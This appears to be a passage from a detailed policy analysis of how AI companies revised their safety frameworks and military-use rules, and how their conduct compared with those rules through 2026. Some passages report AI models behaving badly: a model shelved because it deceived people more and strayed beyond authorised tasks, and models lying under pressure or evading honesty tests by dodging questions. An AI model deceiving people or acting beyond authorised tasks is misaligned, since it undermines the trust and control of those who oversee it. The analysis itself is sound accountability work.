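On the strict measure, the companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The one Zhu finds a better fit is that organisations tend to advertise what looks good to outsiders, though Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything. The other comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which showed how specialists can each know about their own decisions while nobody sees the overall effect. In the same way, the people who write a change log may record only the changes they had in mind, but they would then overlook strengthenings about as often as weakenings.

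The evidence that companies announce weakenings less openly than strengthenings is fairly thin. The gap almost disappears on the lenient measure, with companies failing to mention the topic at all for 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They seem less likely to say plainly that they have weakened a commitment than that they have strengthened one. But that difference depends on distinguishing clear announcements from partial ones, and Zhu's coders disagreed most on that judgement.

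A language model from Anthropic's Claude family first coded all 710 entries. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. The same model then repeated the coding three times. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed with the earlier result, had new copies of the model code them again without seeing the previous answers, and settled the remaining disputes. Two other Claude models separately coded a sample of fifty. No human apart from Zhu coded anything independently.

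The direction of the changes is much better established than how often companies failed to announce them. The models' labels for whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker closely matched Zhu's. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two extra models scored 0.92. On whether the company had announced the change, they scored only about 0.6, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The re-examination lowered the lenient rate of silence from 53% to 30%, but the share of weakenings only from 77% to 75%.

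A model made by Anthropic classified 93% of the changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as weakenings, so there is little sign that it favored the company. Excluding Anthropic lowers the overall share of weakenings to 67%. But all the coders came from one company and followed rules written by one person, so they could share a blind spot that further checks of the same kind would not reveal. Zhu has released the coding materials so that others can repeat the work.

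### Edits without a new version number

Companies sometimes change a document without changing its version label, so two people can download the same version and get different texts. Zhu found nine such cases, which are not counted in the 75%. Most corrected spelling or formatting. The exception was Meta, which by late March 2025 had made two material changes to its earlier framework this way. One deleted the words "match or", which narrowed the scope of the entire document from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones to models that exceed them.

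xAI made a smaller edit in August 2025, when it removed the initials of the UK's AI Security Institute from a list of organisations that had helped it with biological risks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on LessWrong, noticed something similar in the company's report on its model Grok 4. xAI had deleted a reference to testing by the institute a day or two after publication, but left the "last updated" date as it was. The company still said that outside tests had shown the model to be less capable than a human professional at cyberattacks, but no longer said who had done them.

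The Midas Project tries to catch such edits with its Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. In recent entries, Gallagher sees a consistent pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The log is useful because it preserves evidence that might otherwise be lost. But The Midas Project described its method as "public advocacy" in its 2024 launch statement, and an advocacy group looking for broken promises will find more of them than promises that were kept or improved. Its cases show that unannounced edits happen, but measuring how common loosening is requires a count of changes in both directions, like Zhu's.

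### xAI's changing limits

xAI has repeatedly rewritten its framework, tightening some rules while loosening others, though FLI did not accuse it of weakening a pause pledge.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to have its own staff and qualified outsiders attack its safeguards to look for weaknesses. It also said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent catastrophe. The draft included a table of limits on test scores, but each limit was a placeholder, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology.

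By August 2025, xAI had dropped its promise of outside testing and now said that it "may notify" the authorities if it decided this was warranted. But its framework from that month also contained its first firm numerical limits. The company would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

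Both numbers remained in xAI's framework of December 2025, which was in force when FLI's reviewers did their grading. xAI also tightened its definition of a catastrophe. It had focused on events likely to cause more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but switched to California's definition, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

Six months later, xAI removed the numbers. In its framework of 30 June 2026, it says it will decide whether each risk is "acceptable", allowing a margin of safety, and it no longer names the tests it will use. It also adds a full risk assessment at least once a year, covers harmful manipulation for the first time, and promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. METR had found no condition for halting development in an earlier version, so on paper xAI added something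 close to a pause pledge while other companies were loosening theirs.

This pledge is much harder to check than the old limits, because anyone with access to the model could measure how often it lied on MASK, but only xAI can say what it finds acceptable. How much the public lost is debatable, because the limits were not very good. According to the LessWrong critique, the threshold for lying was far too high, and a model could avoid lying without being honest by dodging the question. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. Another objection in the critique was that the test had little to do with whether a model might secretly pursue its own goals. xAI may have dropped the number for that reason or because it was inconvenient, but it hasn't explained why.

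### Why a change log matters

Outsiders face the same difficulty with most revisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They first published the study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025 and have since revised it. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies could do much better just by copying one another.

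xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, which let the researchers see how the changes affected the scores. xAI lost points for dropping its promise of outside testing and for replacing "would" with "may". Google DeepMind lost points in several areas. In version 2, it had named three internal councils with responsibility for safety decisions, but in version 3 it referred only to the "appropriate governance function". That helps to explain FLI's later complaint that nobody could tell which body had the power to stop a release. Google DeepMind had also said it "will" update the safety case for a model, the argument that its risks are acceptable, and changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

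These examples support Zhu's findings less than they seem to, because Zhu used several of them to develop the coding rules. Stelling and colleagues also list only losses for the two companies, but Zhu found that xAI strengthened ten commitments and Google DeepMind seven in the same revisions.

The text alone can't show whether a revision reflects what a company has learned or loosens its commitments. In the case of the councils, Google DeepMind may have reorganised its committees and decided not to print names that would soon be out of date, or it may have wanted to avoid committing itself to bodies that could say no. The new wording would be the same in either case. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can even improve its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes. They argue that outsiders need a log of the changes, with reasons, to tell adaptation from weakening.

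Frequent revision is not in itself evidence of bad faith. Microsoft (2026) told readers of its *Frontier Governance Framework* to expect significant revisions as the technology and the science of managing its risks advance. In such a young field, a company that never changed its rules would probably be neglecting them.

Stelling and colleagues offer Anthropic's version 3.0 as an example of a company explaining itself properly. Yet Zhu found that 58 of the 86 changes in this revision were silent on the strict measure. Both can be right, because Anthropic gave extensive reasons for its main decision, dropping the pause, without listing everything else that changed. For example, it did not mention or explain the loss of a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

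Even a complete log would not settle whether companies are loosening their most burdensome rules faster than the others, as the retreat reading implies. Zhu sorts the commitments into nine categories, including security and the consequences of test results, and reports the amount of silence in each, but not the share of weakenings. The coding sheet is public, so someone could calculate those shares, though they would still have to estimate how burdensome each promise would have been for the company to keep.

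## The reversal of bans on military use

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also reports a reversal in the companies' rules for customers. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "previously banned military applications", gradually changed course between 2024 and 2026, and now actively seek defence work. "Banned" is accurate for OpenAI and Meta and partly accurate for Google, but little evidence supports it for Anthropic.

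### What the earlier rules said

OpenAI had the plainest ban. The Intercept (2024) reported that until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the new version, OpenAI told customers not to use its services to harm themselves or others, for instance by developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military or warfare.

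According to The Decoder, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, but he would not say whether the rule against harming others generally excluded military use. OpenAI gave Army Technology a more specific reason. It said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this work. That would justify an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole clause. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it.

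OpenAI soon went far beyond securing software. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on systems to defend troops against drones. In June 2025 it signed a $200 million Pentagon contract that included prototypes for warfighting. The company argues that the military needs powerful AI because potential adversaries are adopting it too. Yet its *Usage policies* (2025), effective from 29 October, still forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", so that page alone gives a poor idea of what OpenAI does for the military.

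Meta has kept its equally clear ban but exempted some governments. FLI found that the acceptable-use policy for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, contains a general prohibition on "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US government agencies, their defence contractors, and four close allies: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. The exception now covers many of the world's best-funded armed forces. Meta says it wants the United States and its allies to have the best tools for defending themselves, and that downloadable models suit secret work because governments can adapt and run them without sending data to another company.

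Google's rules were narrower. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, it accepted terms that banned the use of DeepMind's technology for military and surveillance work. The ban covered only DeepMind, and Google itself helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage in Project Maven until thousands of employees protested in 2018. It then published AI principles that listed "applications we will not pursue", including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles allowed other military work, and in December 2022 Google won a place on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

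Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and a colleague cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI for national security. In April 2026 about 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, urged Google not to deepen its work with the Pentagon. Within days, reports confirmed that the Pentagon would use Google's Gemini models on classified networks. Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it did not publicly seek firm guarantees.

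FLI quotes no earlier Anthropic ban on military use. Its record of the company begins in November 2024, when Anthropic announced a partnership to supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. FLI describes Anthropic as "an early mover on national-security AI". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* mentions that Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models to incite violence or to develop or design weapons, but a company can forbid those uses and still sell to the military.

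Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were also looser than its ordinary ones, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic thus relaxed its rules for military customers, which is a less serious charge than reversing a ban.

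### Anthropic's refusal

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

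Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. The court's order gives an undisputed account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

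Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

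Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. FLI reports that after a public backlash, OpenAI added a clause that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also says its safeguards will prevent the Pentagon from using its models to power autonomous weapons. The two companies' stated limits are therefore more similar than the government's treatment of them suggests, though the meaning of "intentionally" is open to dispute.

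Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on the day of the meeting with Hegseth. That week, Anthropic cited rivals as a reason to drop its pause pledge, but it kept two other limits even though Hegseth had told it that rivals were not asking for them. This is good evidence that AI companies do not always drop voluntary limits once they become inconvenient.

Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence of whether it would have kept the pause pledge. By refusing, the company risked an agreement worth up to $200 million and, as Hegseth had warned, its other government business. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company now says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. But Anthropic could still train new models and sell them to almost everyone else, which a long pause might have prevented.

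### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. By then, the department had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. No American company had received the label before. Congress wrote the law at issue in the California case to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

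On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government had suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military was running it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

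Lin thought officials' own behaviour undermined their case. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. The day after he signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity.

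The ruling does not require the military to accept a supplier's limits. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another company, but objected to the much broader punishment. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, Reuters reported. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. Neomi Rao, the other judge in the majority, had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had considered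 the same concern and concluded that it applied to every supplier's models.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Until the courts settle the case, a company that wants similar limits cannot know whether it risks losing one contract or its place in the whole defence supply chain.

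### The Minab school strike

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, an attack hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, during the US military campaign there. FLI told its reviewers that the school was hit at least twice and that 175 to 180 people died, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. Its introduction to the Index mentions a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. This figure may be lower because it counts only children.

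The main dispute is whether Claude was involved in the strike. FLI cites reporting by *The Washington Post* that Claude may have been involved in the targeting through Maven, a military system that uses software from the defence contractor Palantir. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this. When FLI gathered its evidence, the US military was still investigating, and the causes of the strike and responsibility for it were still disputed. FLI warned reviewers that some of its entries on military use relied on contested or unverified reports, but it still lists the "reported link" to the strike among its key findings, as an example of the "questionable military engagements" that reviewers criticised.

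When journalists pressed Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in such a strike, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude. He said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

Amodei is right about the wording. Anthropic rules out fully autonomous weapons, but it does not forbid the military from using Claude to suggest targets for a person to approve. The limit would permit a disastrous strike as long as someone had approved it. Critics can reasonably answer that human approval protects civilians only if the person has enough time and information to reject a bad suggestion.

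Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and Lin's order describes the company's limits on military use as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic could therefore lose a contract for defending those limits and still be unable to tell whether the military was observing them. FLI recommends that Anthropic establish stronger safeguards for military use but does not specify any.

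The criticism was also uneven. FLI says reviewers explicitly considered military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Google had moved further from their earlier rules. Anthropic still received the best grade in the domain that covers military use, and one reviewer praised its "good hard red lines" on issues such as domestic surveillance.

### Safety commitment or national policy?

FLI treats military work as a safety issue because a failure can kill people or escalate a conflict. It also worries that defence contracts reward companies for relaxing their rules and for putting capability and speed ahead of safety. On this view, OpenAI's deletion resembles the changes to the pause pledges, since a company removed a clear written limit as it began to block something the company wanted to do.

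Others think the decision belongs to governments. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work for it. But he argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Katsas's concern about failed operations is a safety argument against restrictions, because a restriction meant to prevent harm could also endanger soldiers who depend on the model.

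A military ban also differs from a pause pledge in that it depends on who the customer is and what they want the model for, rather than on what the model can do. A company could drop its military ban and still refuse to release any model that lacked adequate safeguards. Someone who believes that democracies need the best military AI may even think that dropping the ban makes the world safer, which is roughly the reason Google and Meta give.

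Whether a company kept its word does not depend on whether that belief is right. OpenAI and Google withdrew limits they had published, and Meta made large exceptions to one of its own. But these changes are weak evidence that the companies have become more willing to release models they consider dangerous, so they add little to FLI's finding about pausing.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability, and engineers could in principle test whether a model makes too many mistakes. Its limit on mass surveillance concerns how much power a government should have over its citizens, so the objection would remain even if Claude worked perfectly. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, rather than a private company, makes military decisions, but he does not think this obliges Anthropic to supply the tools for all of them.

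## Whether the companies' conduct weakened with their words

Finding out whether the companies' conduct weakened along with their wording requires comparing each decision with the rule in force at the time, because a company can loosen a promise and still behave as carefully as before, or break a promise it hasn't changed.

Compliance means less when the rules require little. If Alder, the invented company, changes "must pause" to "may pause" and then launches its model without working filters, it has still followed its rules. So it also matters whether companies held back when their frameworks didn't require it.

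### The record before 2026

Well before companies rewrote most of their pause pledges, they were failing to show that they kept their voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. These included promises to have their models tested for dangers both internally and externally, to protect their model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

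Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company shares safety information with the government, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers each scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

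The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Meta scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The four companies that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) later accused of retreating averaged about 77%, far more than the other twelve.

A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, because companies have good reasons to say little about how they prevent theft. Eleven companies scored zero in that area, and the average was 17%. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

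Some of the other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there.

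The scores cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether companies were getting better or worse, but they do give a baseline. Even the best companies had not publicly documented everything they promised, and the typical company had documented about half.

The clearest breach in this period was by xAI, which FLI did not accuse of weakening a pause pledge. In August 2025 xAI published its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, and that model scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably more dangerous with models that can act on their own, as coding models often do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

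### Two disputed releases in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most advanced coding model, under the framework it had adopted ten months earlier. It was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cyberattacks, and Gallagher reads the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

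In its defence, OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the wording separately and found it unambiguous. Even if OpenAI did intend this, the safeguards would depend on a test it could not yet run reliably.

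Google's case concerns an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The version released on 12 February scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the gain on this test was plainly material.

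When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If Google did the extra tests before the launch, it probably kept its promise, which was to evaluate the model. But it published nothing at the time that would let anyone check.

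Since then, Google has updated its framework. In July its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body to test the most advanced models, similar to the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September Google was discussing such a body with Anthropic and OpenAI. An outside tester could have established whether Deep Think was running on a new model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that testers can change what companies do only if, among other things, companies have to fix the faults that testers find. Until such a body exists, Google decides whether an upgrade is big enough to need new tests.

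### Anthropic's missing filters and restricted model

Anthropic's record in 2026 includes both a failure to apply a rule it had kept and restraint that its policy did not demand.

Anthropic disclosed the failure on 14 August in its second Risk Report. Its filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025, when the company introduced the filters, until April 2026. There were 133 million such conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody at the company noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk once it found out.

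Contractors are a smaller and more easily identified group than the public, which probably limited the danger. The gap was still a serious lapse in the safeguard that Anthropic's defenders cite most often as proof that it keeps burdensome promises. But the timing doesn't fit a decline in the company's conduct. The gap opened in the same month that the filters were introduced, nine months before Anthropic loosened its policy, and the company closed it two months after the policy change.

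The new policy may even have helped to expose it, because the Risk Reports were part of what Anthropic offered in place of the pledge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits to having doubted these reports at first. The August one changed Mowshowitz's mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it could have withheld.

The restraint concerned Mythos, a model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 but did not release to the general public. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. A single run could cost less than $50, according to the Future of Life Institute.

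Under the policy then in force, a model's skill at breaking into computers did not oblige Anthropic to delay. Anthropic therefore did more than its remaining pledge required, only weeks after removing the stricter one. Someone who expected the company to release whatever it could as soon as it was free to would have predicted the opposite.

Restricting a release is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, though. Anthropic could keep working on its models, and in June it released a successor with added safeguards, Fable 5, to everyone. Within days, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, a firmer restriction than Anthropic had chosen.

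### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A harder test of the new policy, over the threshold for automated AI research, began in the summer. Anthropic can cross that threshold either by observing that AI has doubled the speed of progress or by expecting that it will.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version that Anthropic gave to METR. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

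Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold at the time. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

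Holden Karnofsky had argued that Anthropic would assess risks more frankly once a bad result no longer meant an automatic pause. The private report gives this some support, since Anthropic's staff wrote in it that they might have crossed the threshold. But the public version gave the reassuring answer on a very close call, even though the company had removed most of the penalty for giving the other one. Presumably either other pressures remained or the staff preferred a definite answer to a vague one.

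METR also investigated the speed of research directly between 12 August and 29 October, by interviewing Anthropic's researchers and studying internal training data and test scores from unreleased models. Most of the team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

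The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. With different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa points out that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

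A doubling of overall progress implies that AI is helping researchers far more than the number two suggests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better models come from more computing power for training and from better methods. If computing power is growing no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding new methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of the improvement:

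2² = 4 to 3² = 9

Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the true speed-up in researchers' work is now about tenfold. Estimates from Anthropic's staff averaged about twelvefold in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, though on different grounds. In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider this model to have met the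 threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the documentation was about a single model and the statement to investors was about where the company's research was heading.

### What the November statement obliged Anthropic to do

When a model reaches this threshold, the policy requires an outside review of the Risk Report. It also requires Anthropic to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its serious rivals are careful. The first condition is hard to meet given OpenAI's recent models, and the second fails if even one serious rival is careless or secretive. Anthropic could therefore announce that a model had reached the threshold, continue without delay, and probably still comply with its policy.

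The old policy would have constrained Anthropic much more, since the company had promised not to train or release such a model before defining the safeguards the model needed. Anthropic dropped that promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

It is less clear whether the old promise would have applied in November. The pace of progress can double from a slow start and still fall short of the fixed standard in version 2.2. But Karnofsky had said that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and the company reached at least one of them in well under a year.

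Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile called on the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that he published this appeal on 12 September, while METR was still gathering its evidence. Anthropic's stock market filing gives little sign that it will slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but wants the rest of Amodei's plan to apply to everyone. Mowshowitz also describes using AI to improve AI as Anthropic's core business plan, since the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

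### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI has not changed its framework since April 2025, so changes in wording cannot explain differences in how it has behaved under the framework. In February 2026 the company read the requirements for GPT-5.3-Codex narrowly and released the model. In August it paused some training after early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

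OpenAI thus took its promise to halt at that level seriously enough to disrupt its own schedule. But the company itself decided which safeguards were adequate, so outsiders cannot be confident that it paused everything it should have.

A second decision followed in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

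Here OpenAI gave up a finished product, or something close to one, because of how it behaved in tests. This came closer to the pauses that companies had pledged than anything else a company did in 2026, but Jain cited OpenAI's own standards, which the company can revise without outside approval. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model.

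### Do the cases show a decline?

| Case | Rule in force | What the company did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 to April 2026 | Use filters against biological weapons | Left them off for contractors' conversations | Apparently not, through an oversight |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release a model only if it lies less than half the time on MASK | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% | No, on the plain wording |
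| OpenAI, February 2026 | Add safeguards for a model rated High for cyberattacks | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without clearly meeting the standard | Disputed |
| Google, February 2026 | Evaluate models again after a material improvement | Upgraded Deep Think, citing old tests and then unpublished new ones | Unclear |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | No duty to delay because of hacking ability | Kept Mythos from the general public | Did more than its policy required |
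| OpenAI, August 2026 | Have safeguards during development at the Critical level | Paused some training and moved other work to more secure systems | Probably, but OpenAI judges what is adequate |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Meet its own alignment standards before release | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delay highly capable models only under certain conditions | Announced that it had met the threshold for faster research | No clear breach |

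The timing of these cases does not support the idea that the companies' conduct weakened along with their commitments. The two clearest failures began in 2025, and both involved promises that had not yet been weakened. The most striking acts of restraint came in 2026, after both Anthropic and OpenAI had loosened their pledges.

But companies also had much more reason to hold back in 2026, with models that could break into almost any operating system, than they did with the chatbots of 2023. A company could become less cautious overall and still restrain itself more often because its models had become much more dangerous. Nobody knows how the same company would have treated Mythos or Astra three years earlier, so nobody can tell from its restraint whether it became less cautious.

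The evidence is also uneven, because companies tend to announce their restraint, while The Midas Project looks for broken promises and has little reason to record a model that a company quietly delayed. None of the cases involves Meta, so they cannot show how the company behaved after replacing its automatic halt. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked at conduct as well as text, and the institute reports a gap between reassuring public statements and commercial behaviour at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. That criticism is partly about the companies' stance on legislation, so it is not direct evidence about their decisions to release models.

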